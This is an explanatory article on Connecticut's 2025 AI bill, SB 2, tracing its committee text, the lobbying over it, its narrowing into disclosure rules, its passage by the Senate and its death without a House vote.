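# Connecticut's AI bill SB 2 in 2025: how it was rewritten, passed by the Senate and left to die in the House

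## The bill that left committee in April 2025

Senate Bill 2 of 2025, "An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence", proposed a general law on how private companies in Connecticut build and use AI. The version that left committee in April, sponsored by State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, would have required businesses to guard against discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Maroney then cut the bill down to a set of disclosure rules. The Senate passed it on 14 May, but it died on 4 June without a vote in the House of Representatives. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a review of 210 state bills, cites it as an example of a broad framework that lawmakers narrowed to get it passed.

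### The failure of 2024

Maroney, a former House member, had become the legislature's specialist in data privacy and AI. In 2024, Senate Democratic leaders gave his earlier bill on private-sector AI the same number, SB 2, to mark it as a caucus priority. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, thought the bill premature and worried about its effect on the state's technology sector. The Senate passed it over his objections on 24 April 2024, on a party-line vote of 24 to 12. According to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*, Microsoft and IBM favoured the bill, the Consumer Technology Association opposed it, and Google, by Maroney's account, had moved from opposition to neutrality.

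The bill still had to pass the House, where Speaker Matt Ritter, another Democrat, had already warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote while the governor's concerns remained. If Ritter had quietly let the bill die, Lamont would not have had to threaten a veto in public. After the Senate vote, however, Ritter said the administration would have to state outright that it would veto the bill. Lamont did so, and the bill was dead by 7 May, the day before the session ended, as Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat* reported. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) attributed the outcome to a standoff between Ritter and Lamont. Maroney promised to return the next year with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition".

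The second attempt followed the same procedure as the first. Connecticut's General Assembly works through joint committees of senators and representatives. A committee that approves a bill, often after rewriting it as a "substitute", sends it to the floor, though other committees may have to approve it too. The Speaker decides which bills come up in the House, so a bill can have majority support and still never get a vote. The 2025 session had to end by 4 June, and any bill that had not passed both chambers by then was dead. Overriding a governor's veto takes two-thirds of the members of each chamber, or 24 of the 36 senators and 101 of the 151 representatives. Maroney's 2024 bill got exactly 24 votes in the Senate, but the House never voted on it, so it did not reach the governor.

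The 2025 bill began in the General Law Committee, whose Senate chair was Maroney. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2025) records that the committee produced a full draft on 19 February, held a hearing on 26 February and approved a substitute on 21 March. The substitute, called the committee bill here, reached the Senate on 9 April as File No. 603. Its purpose, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), was to hold AI systems that make important decisions about people to the fairness standard that Connecticut's anti-discrimination laws already set for such decisions.

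### Which systems the committee bill covered

Most of the duties in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) depended on four definitions that fit inside one another.

The bill defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disadvantages people in a group protected by state or federal law. Because the definition covered only unlawful outcomes, the bill required companies to look for and guard against what other laws already forbade, without making any new kind of unequal treatment illegal. The definition excluded testing a system for bias and using one to widen a pool of applicants for the sake of diversity.

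A "consequential decision" was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Connecticut resident in employment (hiring, dismissal, pay and promotion), education, lending and credit, housing, insurance, legal services, essential government services or health care. A "high-risk AI system" was one intended to make such a decision or to be a "substantial factor" in making one. The bill excluded a list of technologies, including spellcheckers, spreadsheets, spam filters and video games, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

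Much therefore depended on how the bill defined "substantial factor". An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it altered the outcome of a consequential decision. The definition expressly included any prediction or recommendation about a person that served as a basis for the decision. It excluded an output if a person took part in the data processing that produced it, "meaningfully considered" the data, and had the authority to change or influence the result.

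A landlord might buy software that scores rental applicants. If the landlord rejected everyone below a certain score, the score would be a basis for the decision and the software would be high-risk. If an employee worked through each applicant's data as part of the scoring and could change the score, the exclusion would apply, and the software might fall outside the high-risk rules altogether. It is not clear whether the exclusion would have covered an employee who saw only the finished score and then decided, because its wording concerned a person's part in producing the output. The bill also did not define "meaningfully".

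### Duties along the supply chain

The committee bill defined three roles for businesses. A developer builds an AI system or substantially modifies one. An integrator puts someone else's high-risk system into a product or service it offers to others. A deployer uses the system, as an employer, a landlord or a college might. From 1 October 2026, all three would have had to take "reasonable care" to shield consumers from any risk of algorithmic discrimination that the business knew about or could reasonably have foreseen. For developers and integrators, but not deployers, the duty would have covered only risks arising from the system's intended and contracted uses.

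Reasonable care is a loose standard, and the bill gave companies a more definite way to show they had met it. If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had complied with the specific requirements for its role. The presumption was rebuttable, so the attorney general could still try to prove otherwise. For most companies, then, the law would in practice have meant following those requirements.

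The bill required developers to give downstream businesses documentation covering the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the types of training data, the system's limitations, how the developer had evaluated it for performance and for the mitigation of discrimination, and how a person should monitor it in use. Developers also had to publish a statement describing the kinds of high-risk systems they offered and how they managed the risks. An integrator needed a binding contract with the developer before building a high-risk system into a product, stating which of them would provide the documentation. Integrators also had to publish a similar statement of their own. None of these provisions required a company to reveal trade secrets.

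The bill placed its heaviest duties on deployers. Each needed a risk management policy and programme, which it had to review and update over the life of the system. Whether the programme was reasonable depended on the deployer's size, the nature of its systems, the sensitivity and volume of the data, and the guidance in recognised risk frameworks. The bill named two frameworks, the AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The first is voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published in 2023. It divides the work into four functions: governing (settling who is responsible), mapping (setting out what a system is for and whom it could harm), measuring the risks, and managing them. ISO/IEC 42001, published the same year, is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, and outside auditors can certify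 a company against it. A deployer could also rely on another recognised framework if it was at least as strict as the bill.

Each deployer also had to complete an impact assessment of every high-risk system at deployment, at least once a year after that, and within ninety days of a substantial modification. The assessment was a written review of the system's purpose and benefits, its input data and outputs, its measured performance, any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination and the steps taken against it, and its monitoring. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment done for another law would count if it was similar enough. The attorney general could demand to see these documents in an investigation, but the bill did not make deployers publish them. Deployers did have to post a statement on their websites about the systems they used, how they handled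 the risks and what information they collected.

A deployer could transfer most of this work to the developer by contract if it kept to the system's disclosed uses, had not trained the system solely on its own data, and made the developer's impact assessment available to consumers. The deployer still had to use reasonable care and give individuals the required notices.

The bill required a deployer to notify the attorney general within ninety days of discovering that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination to at least 1,000 consumers. Developers had the same deadline and threshold, but they also had to report if their own testing showed that such harm was reasonably likely to have happened, and they had to notify their known deployers as well as the attorney general.

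### What individuals would have received

Before using a high-risk system on someone, the deployer had to tell that person and explain in plain language what the system was for and what was being decided. If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to give the main reasons, including how much and in what way the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The person could then examine the personal data the system had used and correct mistakes in it.

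The bill allowed an appeal only where the adverse decision rested on inaccurate personal data, and it required a human to review the appeal only if that was technically feasible. An applicant who believed that the system had weighed correct data unfairly would have been entitled to an explanation but could not have appealed under the bill.

### General-purpose models and synthetic content

Some provisions applied beyond the makers and users of high-risk systems. The bill defined a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many applications. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. If a high-risk system could use such a model, the model's developer had to provide, as far as feasible, the documentation others would need for their impact assessments. The bill exempted models released with public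 parameters under a free and open-source licence, and models that companies kept for internal purposes. A developer that relied on the internal-use exemption still had to maintain a risk framework, whose required parts match NIST's four functions.

The bill required any business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers to tell them they were dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. Developers of systems that generate images, audio or video had to make sure the output was marked as synthetic, in a way consumers could detect, by the time anyone other than its creator first saw or heard it. The marking rule exempted plain text, content published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and content unlikely to mislead a reasonable person. Evidently artistic or satirical works needed only a lighter label.

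### Enforcement and exemptions

Only the attorney general could enforce these rules. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice under the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), the state's general consumer protection law, but the bill did not let injured people sue for damages under CUTPA, as they normally can.

For the first year, from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027, the bill required the attorney general to send a notice of violation before suing if a cure was possible, and gave the company sixty days to cure the violation. After that, the attorney general could decide whether to allow a cure, considering factors such as the number of violations, the size of the business and the likelihood of injury to the public. A separate defence, with no end date, protected a company that found its own violation through red-teaming (adversarial testing to expose a system's faults),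 cured it within sixty days, gave the attorney general evidence that it had mitigated any harm, and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

Neither that defence nor the presumption of reasonable care would have helped a company in any other lawsuit. The Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association, which supported the bill largely because it established accountability for critical decisions made by AI, called this protection of existing rights "essential". It testified that if a lending system discriminated by gender, for example, the borrower could still sue under existing credit discrimination law.

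The bill treated an insurer as fully compliant if it maintained a written AI programme that met the Insurance Commissioner's requirements, and a bank as fully compliant if its regulators already imposed equivalent rules on high-risk AI. It also excluded systems with federal approval, such as medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration.

### The economic development half

The rest of the bill was meant to build up the state's AI industry. Its main measure was a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets companies test products for a limited time under lighter legal requirements. Applicants would submit a risk assessment and a plan for dealing with any harm, and the Department of Economic and Community Development would decide within thirty days. Successful applicants could test for up to eighteen months, with extensions for good cause, and would have to report every quarter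 on performance and risks. The bill exempted them from its anti-discrimination duties for anything they did within the programme.

The bill also provided for an online "Connecticut AI Academy", a technology advisory board, a plan for moving university inventions into business, and a secure computing cluster for sharing health data with researchers. Its statement of purpose listed other items, including an AI symposium, a fellowship programme and a ban on spreading certain synthetic intimate images.

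### Broader than in 2024, and narrower

Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on privacy and technology law, told the committee that the new bill was "significantly more expansive" than the one the Senate had passed in 2024, and that it would be among the most extensive AI regulations in the country. The forum had been much more positive a year earlier, when its *Setting the Stage* called the 2024 bill a "groundbreaking step". Rice was testifying on the February draft, before the committee adjusted its terms, but the main additions she was referring to remained in the April version.

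The 2025 bill added integrators as a third class of regulated business and put documentation duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models. *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024) summarizes the 2024 bill, which set out duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems and mentioned general-purpose models mostly in the watermarking rules and as a subject for a working group. The committee had already softened the 2025 bill's documentation duties by April. *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (2025), an analysis of the February draft by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes a requirement to keep technical records of how a model was trained and tested. The April text no longer contained that requirement.

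In other respects the bill had become narrower. Its list of consequential decisions no longer included those in criminal justice. Under the 2024 bill, an AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in a decision and was "capable of altering" the outcome; now it had to alter the outcome. The 2025 bill allowed an appeal only if the data were wrong, whereas the 2024 bill had allowed one against any adverse decision by a high-risk system. The threshold of 1,000 consumers for notifying the attorney general was also new. David Deroches of the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information told the same hearing that the 2025 version weakened consumer protection to ease the burden on business. His complaint is compatible with Rice's, because the bill would have covered more companies while giving a person turned down for a job or a flat somewhat less to invoke against the decision.

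The concessions did not win over Governor Lamont. In late April, Maroney said that he hoped to find a middle ground by mid-May but that Lamont still opposed SB 2 as written, according to Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025).

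## The objections and the two rewrites of May 2025

At the General Law Committee's hearing on 26 February, few witnesses rejected the whole bill. Most of the businesses and institutions that testified liked the half on training and economic development, but asked the committee to leave them out of the regulatory half or change its terms. Civil rights and consumer groups complained that the regulatory half already left out too many companies. The witnesses' main objections to the February draft still applied to the April text, because the committee's March substitute mostly clarified definitions.

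### What businesses and institutions wanted

The Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA), a statewide employers' group, asked for an exemption for small firms. Its lobbyist Chris Davis argued in CBIA's *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* that many small firms lacked the time and resources to comply and might give up useful AI tools instead. CBIA's *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* (2025) gave the example of a small employer filling a vacancy. By CBIA's reading, the employer would need impact assessments for the algorithms of each job board or social network where it advertised, and for any tools it used to suggest a salary range, filter and parse CVs, or schedule interviews.

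The list overstates what the April text required. One assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and a scheduling tool would have needed none unless it was a substantial factor in the hiring decision. But the bill applied to businesses of any size, and a firm with no compliance staff had some reason to worry. In *Senate Bill 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence*, Olander (2025) requested the same small-business exemption on behalf of the Connecticut River Valley Chamber of Commerce, which has more than 550 members.

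Hospitals wanted health care removed from the bill altogether. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the industry's opposition, and three hospital operators filed nearly identical testimony. Yale New Haven Health said the definitions reached "practically every use of AI in healthcare", according to the Connecticut General Assembly's report on the hearing. Hartford HealthCare proposed a narrower change, exempting health systems that inventoried, monitored and assessed their own AI, and lifting the rules on consequential decisions where a health system's policy kept a human in the loop.

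Three insurance trade groups submitted identical testimony pointing out that Connecticut already regulated insurers closely and that its insurance department had recently issued a bulletin on their use of AI. The health insurers' association wanted the bill's limited exemption for organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, to include health insurers.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimated that complying with the bill in Connecticut would cost about $224 million. According to the committee's report, the group's witness, Brianna January, explained the steps behind the estimate, but the report gives only the total, not the number of firms, the cost per firm or the period covered. Because those details are missing and the estimate came from an opponent of the bill, it is weak evidence of what SB 2 would have cost.

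January also argued that notices and impact assessments could reveal sensitive business information, and that the state should instead reward developers who complied and strengthen its existing civil rights laws. The Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank in Connecticut, also proposed incentives for voluntary compliance. Thierer (2025), testifying for another free-market institute in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, wanted the state to leave AI companies free to innovate and hold them to existing laws against harm and discrimination. In May, Maroney took up the idea of rewarding compliance.

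Some of the larger technology companies were more accommodating. Workday, which sells personnel software, supported the duty of care and the accompanying presumption. It asked the committee to redefine "substantial factor", because it thought the bill's definition would cover low-risk tools, and to make clear that deployers remained responsible for their own legal obligations even when a developer handled their paperwork. (The committee's report attributes several of Workday's requests to Accenture, a consultancy that took no position on the bill.) The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, supported risk management programmes and impact assessments, and asked that the provisions on general-purpose models follow the European Union's AI Act.

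The State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group, asked lawmakers to drop the categories of integrator and general-purpose model, and to treat a system as high-risk only if no human reviewed its decisions. Another industry coalition, the New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association, objected to letting people examine the data behind an adverse decision, which it said conflicted with rights already in the Connecticut Data Privacy Act.

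### The case that the bill was already too weak

The Connecticut branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called the exemptions "overly broad". It also argued that impact assessments would protect nobody if companies only had to complete them, without correcting the discrimination they found. This was partly right about the April text. Deployers would have had to run a programme for mitigating risks and check every year that their systems were not discriminating, but a deployer that did so would have been presumed to have used reasonable care even if its system went on to discriminate.

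The state conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said SB 2 "could be a strong bill" but opposed it unless lawmakers closed its loopholes. The advocacy group Consumer Reports wanted to remove the exemptions for entire industries and the opportunity to cure violations, and to let individuals sue. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, supported the bill's core but feared that companies could use its exceptions to avoid complying. Consumer Reports and CDT both wanted people to receive fuller information before a decision, when they could still act on it.

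Other groups were more willing to accept the bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center supported it and proposed improvements in *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025). In March, a coalition letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *S.B. 1249, An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), urged legislators to reject Governor Lamont's alternative, SB 1249, and to strengthen and pass legislation like SB 2.

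An exemption for small firms or hospitals would have added to the loopholes these groups were complaining about. Maroney's next proposal avoided that problem by making the anti-discrimination measures voluntary for everyone.

### A reward in place of a duty

In May, Maroney filed two amendments, numbered LCO 8188 and LCO 8464 by the office that drafts legislation. Either would have replaced the whole text of the committee bill. Both omitted the duty of reasonable care, the category of integrator and the rules for general-purpose models. Companies would no longer have had to assess their systems for discrimination, but those that did could have gained some protection in court.

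The protection concerned private lawsuits under CUTPA. Section 42-110g lets people who have lost money or property through an unfair trade practice sue for compensation, and lets the court add punitive damages. The drafts barred punitive damages for algorithmic discrimination if the discrimination did not result from a "wanton, wilful or grossly negligent" act or omission and the company had followed specified good practices. The company would still have owed compensation, and the drafts preserved other legal claims and the attorney general's existing powers.

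The second condition differed for developers and deployers, as the Connecticut General Assembly's text of LCO 8188 shows. A deployer could satisfy it in either of two ways:

- by complying fully with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equally strict recognised framework; or
- by carrying out most of what the committee bill had required of deployers, including a risk management programme, annual impact assessments, an annual check for discrimination and a public statement.

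A developer could either follow a recognised framework or give its customers documentation about the system's uses, training data, limitations and testing. Either way, it also had to give deployers the information they needed for their impact assessments, and publish and update a statement about its systems. Oddly, the developer had to provide the impact assessment information even when a deployer followed the NIST framework and so did not have to complete the assessment listed in the draft.

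The framework option had a further difficulty, because a court would have had to work out what "full compliance" with NIST's voluntary guidance meant.

The drafts addressed much of what businesses had objected to. A small firm that could not afford annual assessments could skip them without breaking the law, and Chamber of Progress and the Yankee Institute had asked for incentives of roughly this kind. But the reward for doing the assessments was probably too small to change much behaviour. It had value only if someone sued under CUTPA, proved unlawful discrimination and persuaded the court that the company deserved punishment as well. A company that thought this unlikely would have had little reason to pay for assessments.

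LCO 8188 limited the protection to CUTPA claims "founded in tort" (a civil wrong other than a breach of contract). LCO 8464 broadened it somewhat, to any action under section 42-110g.

The two drafts differed more in what they gave individuals. Both required companies to disclose when a consumer was dealing with AI, unless that was obvious, and to give notice before a high-risk system contributed to a consequential decision. LCO 8188 required the notice to explain how the system's output would be used, whether a human would review that output or the decision, and where the person's data came from. That was close to what Consumer Reports and CDT had wanted. But the draft gave people no reasons after an adverse decision, no chance to correct their data and no appeal.

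LCO 8464 shortened the advance notice and restored the requirement to give reasons and the right to correct data. It also let people appeal any adverse decision made with a high-risk system, with human review where technically feasible, unless an appeal would not be in their interest. The committee bill had allowed appeals only over inaccurate data, so Maroney was offering individuals more on this point while asking much less of companies.

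He did not get either draft adopted. MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025) reports that he had offered to replace the obligations with incentives, but that the bill passed without them.

### What the Senate-passed bill kept

Maroney had filed the punitive-damages drafts alone, but Senate Amendment A had nine sponsors, including four Republican senators. The amendment removed the incentives along with the duties. The definitions still mentioned developers, but the only provision in the regulatory sections directed at them was an outreach programme the attorney general was to run for small businesses. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025) also lists the marking of synthetic content among the deleted provisions.

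The Connecticut General Assembly's text of the amendment left four main requirements, all starting on 1 October 2026:

- Any business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers had to disclose that it was AI, unless this was obvious.
- Before a high-risk system made or contributed to a consequential decision, the deployer had to notify the person and state the system's purpose and the nature of the decision.
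- After an adverse decision, the deployer had to give the main reasons, including the system's contribution and the type and source of the data.
- The person could correct wrong data and could appeal if the decision rested on it, with human review where technically feasible.

Only the attorney general could enforce these requirements, as BSA had wanted. Consumer Reports had asked lawmakers to remove the period in which companies could cure a violation, and the bill no longer included one.

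Several other changes match requests made at the hearing. The punitive-damages drafts had already taken insurance off the list of consequential decisions, and Amendment A took health care off it too. The amendment also exempted HIPAA-covered entities, which include health plans as well as hospitals, so health insurers got what they had asked for. As the telecommunications association had wanted, people could still correct mistakes in their personal data, but the bill no longer entitled them to examine the data first. CBIA did not get a small-business exemption, although the amendment freed firms of every size from the assessments and risk programmes it had complained about. These matches do not prove that any particular witness caused a change, since Maroney was also negotiating with the governor.

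The new exemptions covered whole organisations, not just health care decisions, so a hospital using AI to screen candidates for an office job would not have had to tell the candidates. The amendment also exempted anyone carrying out a federal contract. The committee's version of the bill had limited the contractor exemption to work for the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and NASA, and had excluded high-risk systems used for employment or housing decisions from it. Under the Senate-passed bill, a defence manufacturer could have used AI to hire without giving any of the bill's notices.

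Amendment A made the bill broader in other places. It dropped the committee bill's provisions that treated banks and insurers as compliant if they met certain other rules. A life insurer would therefore have had to notify job applicants about AI screening, even though the bill did not cover its insurance decisions.

The definition of "substantial factor" also widened. Both punitive-damages drafts and Amendment A returned to the looser 2024 test, under which an output only had to be capable of altering the outcome, and dropped the committee bill's exclusion for human involvement. The State Privacy and Security Coalition had asked for a narrower definition. The change was probably acceptable in part because meeting the definition now triggered only disclosure duties.

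| | Committee bill | Punitive-damages drafts | Senate-passed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None, but good practice protects against punitive damages | None |
| Impact assessment by deployer | Required | Optional, as one route to that protection | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes; fullest in LCO 8188 | Yes |
| Reasons after an adverse decision | Yes | LCO 8464 only | Yes |
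| Appeal | Only over inaccurate data | None in LCO 8188; any adverse decision in LCO 8464 | Only over incorrect data |
| Test for "substantial factor" | Alters the outcome; human-involvement exclusion | Can alter the outcome; no exclusion | Can alter the outcome; no exclusion |
| Report to attorney general | If at least 1,000 people harmed | None | None |
| Health care and insurance decisions | Both covered | Health care only | Neither |

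### One employer and 5,000 applicants

Suppose a retailer uses software to score 5,000 job applicants and rejects everyone below a cut-off. The software lowers the score of anyone with a gap in employment, so the retailer wrongly rejects 1,200 well-qualified women who had taken time off to care for children. The data on the gaps are accurate, but discrimination law forbids the effect. The retailer is neither a HIPAA-covered entity nor a federal contractor.

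Under the committee bill, the retailer would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, and would have had to notify all 5,000 applicants. The assessment might have exposed the problem, although the bill did not require a statistical comparison of men and women. If the retailer discovered the discrimination, it would have had ninety days to report it to the attorney general because more than 1,000 people had been harmed, but it would not have had to report harm to 900. The attorney general could have sued the retailer for failing to use reasonable care. If the case arose in the law's first year and the violation could be cured, the attorney general would first have had to give the retailer sixty days to cure it.

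A rejected applicant would have received the main reasons for the decision and could have examined her data. She could not have appealed if she found the data correct, and the bill gave her no right to sue.

LCO 8188 would have given her a detailed notice before the decision but nothing after it. LCO 8464 would have given her the reasons and let her appeal even though the data were accurate. It was the only version that would have let her challenge the weight the software gave to the gap. But her appeal would have concerned only her own case, and neither draft required the retailer to look for a pattern or report one.

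The retailer's good practices, if it had any, would have mattered only in a CUTPA suit. It is doubtful that the rejected applicant could have brought one, because she would have had to show a loss of money or property and persuade a court that rejecting her was conduct in "trade or commerce".

The Senate-passed bill would have required the retailer to notify all 5,000 applicants and give reasons to those it rejected. The 1,200 women could not have appealed. The attorney general could have used the bill to punish the retailer for failing to send notices, but not for the discrimination itself.

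The wider definition would have mattered if a recruiter had taken part in the scoring and could have changed the results. The committee bill's high-risk rules might not have applied in that case, but the Senate-passed bill would still have required the notices and reasons.

Under every version of the bill, the applicant could have brought a claim under existing employment discrimination law. Connecticut's ban already applied to hiring, though lawmakers did not write automated hiring tools into it until 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A claim like hers usually requires evidence that a practice disadvantages one group, and the employer can answer that the practice is necessary for the job. A statement of reasons might have told her that her employment history had lowered her score, but she would have needed figures on the other applicants to show that the software had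 disadvantaged women generally. The committee bill would have made it more likely that the retailer had checked for such a disadvantage and that the attorney general knew the result. Under the Senate-passed bill, she or a public agency would probably have had to obtain the retailer's records and do the analysis themselves.

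## The Senate vote, the veto threat and the House's inaction

Two more committees had to approve SB 2 before the Senate could take it up. The Judiciary Committee did so on 6 May by 28 votes to 11, largely along party lines, and the Appropriations Committee followed on 12 May. Keating (2025), in *Proposed CT artificial intelligence law moves forward*, reported that John Kissel, a Republican senator from Enfield, told the Judiciary Committee he would oppose the bill until legislators and Lamont reached "a meeting of the minds". Eight days later, Kissel and three other Republican senators sponsored the amendment that got the bill through the Senate, although Lamont had not agreed to it.

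### The day of the vote

On the morning of 14 May, Maroney announced that he had rewritten the discrimination sections to reward companies for good practice instead of imposing duties on them. He also joined the Senate's two Democratic leaders, President Pro Tempore Martin Looney and Majority Leader Bob Duff, at a press conference to stress that the bill was a priority for their caucus. Lamont told reporters that day that he was "really cautious about the bill".

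Even the incentives met resistance, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*, and Maroney decided to remove those sections. Government Technology's *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill* reports that he reached a deal with Senate Republicans at about 9:30 p.m. Debate on a 35-page amendment began an hour later, and the Senate voted shortly before midnight. The 2024 debate had lasted more than four hours.

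Maroney did not know whether the deal would satisfy the governor. He told reporters that Lamont's office had seemed agreeable to transparency rules in earlier talks, but "that was before there were words on paper".

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 4. All 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans voted for it (CT Mirror, 2025). Paul Cicarella, the senior Republican senator on the General Law Committee, said the revised bill kept significant consumer protections while limiting developers' and users' exposure to lawsuits. He thought the two deleted sections could have discouraged businesses from coming to Connecticut, and he welcomed the AI courses the bill would create. Stephen Harding, the Senate minority leader, said earlier versions would have hindered businesses and hospitals.

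The four opponents were Eric Berthel, Ryan Fazio, Rob Sampson and Tony Hwang. Hwang, who represents Fairfield, thought even the reduced bill was premature and objected to voting late at night on a text that had changed during the day. "We don't need to be the first," he said. "We need to be the best." In Connecticut Senate Republicans' *Senator Tony Hwang Votes Against SB 2* (2025), he added that appeals and documentation requirements would create "new pathways for lawsuits". This was only partly true. The attorney general could have sued a company for failing to give notices or reasons, but the amendment ruled out private suits over such failures and dropped the committee bill's documentation duties for developers.

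Hwang also complained that the bill did not deal fully with racial and cultural bias. A few hours earlier, Maroney had removed the sections that dealt with it most directly to win Republican votes.

Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat who had worked on the issue with Maroney, also objected to the loss of the discrimination rules, though he voted for the bill. The rules had mattered to him and to other members of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, and he said the bill now had "a glaring hole in it". "Broken lives and broken people are often the cost of business," he told the Senate. Maroney apologised to him during the debate.

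The next day Maroney told Pluribus News, "I'm disappointed I didn't do the work necessary to build a bigger coalition." He had promised one after the 2024 defeat. He said he had considered a strong bipartisan vote most important and would try again to address discrimination the following year.

The Senate needed 24 votes to override a veto, and 25 Democrats had voted for the bill, so it could override one without Republican votes. Maroney wanted Republican support because he hoped it would give the bill "more legs in the House" and make it harder for Lamont to keep opposing it.

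### Three weeks on the House calendar

The plan seemed to have some chance at first. After a news conference in Danbury on 15 May, Lamont thanked Maroney for trying to broaden support and said he would look at the new text. He repeated that he did not want Connecticut to scare off innovators by being the first state in the region to regulate AI.

House Speaker Matt Ritter and Majority Leader Jason Rojas met Lamont's chief of staff, Matt Brokman, that morning. Ritter then told reporters that the bill had "a long way to go". He shared the governor's doubts about going first, saying "we're too small" and that it would be easier once other states or Congress had acted. But he offered to help if Maroney and the administration were getting closer. *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* (Craven, 2025) quotes him as saying "We'd love to run the bill" if the two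 sides reached a deal.

The House Republican leader, Vincent Candelora, noted that the Senate margin was large enough to override a veto. But he pointed out that the four opponents included both a conservative, Sampson, and a moderate, Hwang, which to him meant that both ends of the party saw problems in the bill.

On 16 May the bill went onto the House calendar as number 599. The Connecticut General Assembly's bill history lists no further action. On 4 June, the last day of the session, Maroney's office said in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Even MTG Agrees* (2025) that the bill had not made it to the House floor.

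Later accounts report that Lamont threatened a veto, but they do not say when or how. Two days after the session ended, Craven (2025) wrote in *Thousands of bills didn't pass this year* that the House had dropped the bill following a threat. The article quotes Lamont only from 14 May, before the Senate adopted the amendment. CT Mirror also reported that Ritter declined to call the bill after a threat, and Maroney's office gave the same explanation in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). Lamont may have made the threat privately. Ritter had insisted in 2024 that the administration state its position outright, but he had less reason to in 2025 because he openly sided with the governor.

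The veto threat may not have been decisive, because Ritter himself argued against a state AI law both during and after the session. Colorado had already passed a similar law, but on the day of the February hearing Ritter said "Colorado's not enough", according to CT Mirror. Krechevsky (2025), in *At HBJ event, Lamont, Dem, GOP leaders express skepticism on AI regulation*, reports that Ritter told a business forum on 24 June that he had asked Maroney, "Are we going to regulate the moon next?"

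At the same forum, six weeks after he and six other Republicans voted for the bill, Harding said he had misgivings about signing something with "overreaching impacts" into law and would prefer smaller measures, such as a ban on revenge porn. His vote was therefore weak evidence of support for AI regulation.

### Lamont's case and his alternative

Lamont thought Connecticut already had most of the law it needed. He told reporters on 14 May that its consumer protection laws were "really strong" and that the state would hold people accountable for anything illegal they did with AI. Daniel O'Keefe, his commissioner of economic and community development and chief innovation officer, had taken the same position at the February hearing. According to the committee's report, O'Keefe called the bill's anti-discrimination provisions unnecessary and asked the state to strengthen existing regulations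 instead of creating new ones.

Both men worried more about investment. Lamont objected to "every state going out and doing their own thing", with Connecticut "probably stricter and broader than most". He imagined a headline naming Connecticut as a leader in regulating AI, and then thirty other states trying to take its best programmers.

O'Keefe testified by video from Bengaluru, where he was on a trade mission. He said a state with 1 per cent of the US population should not be the first in its region, and only the second after Colorado, to define the terms of AI regulation. Entrepreneurs would take the bill to mean "You can't take risks here," he said. He feared that companies would leave rather than comply, and he wanted Connecticut to work with neighbouring states if Washington did not act. He cited historical cases in which attempts to ban a technology had damaged economies. These were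 weak precedents for SB 2, which would have regulated certain uses of AI without banning it, and even weaker ones for the disclosure rules that remained in May.

The governor had his own bill, SB 1249. Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out four measures:

- The state's chief data officer would identify and publish government data that AI developers could use.
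- O'Keefe's department would draw up a plan for a regulatory sandbox by January 2026.
- Connecticut Innovations, the state's venture capital arm, would set up a fund for AI and quantum technology companies and could invest up to $50 million in it.
- A person or company facing a legal claim, including one for discrimination, generally could not use as a defence the fact that an AI system had committed the act.

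The fourth measure was Lamont's answer to algorithmic discrimination. It would have stopped an employer from blaming its software for an unlawful rejection, but it would not have required the employer to tell the applicant that it had used software. An applicant who did not know this would have found it hard to start a claim.

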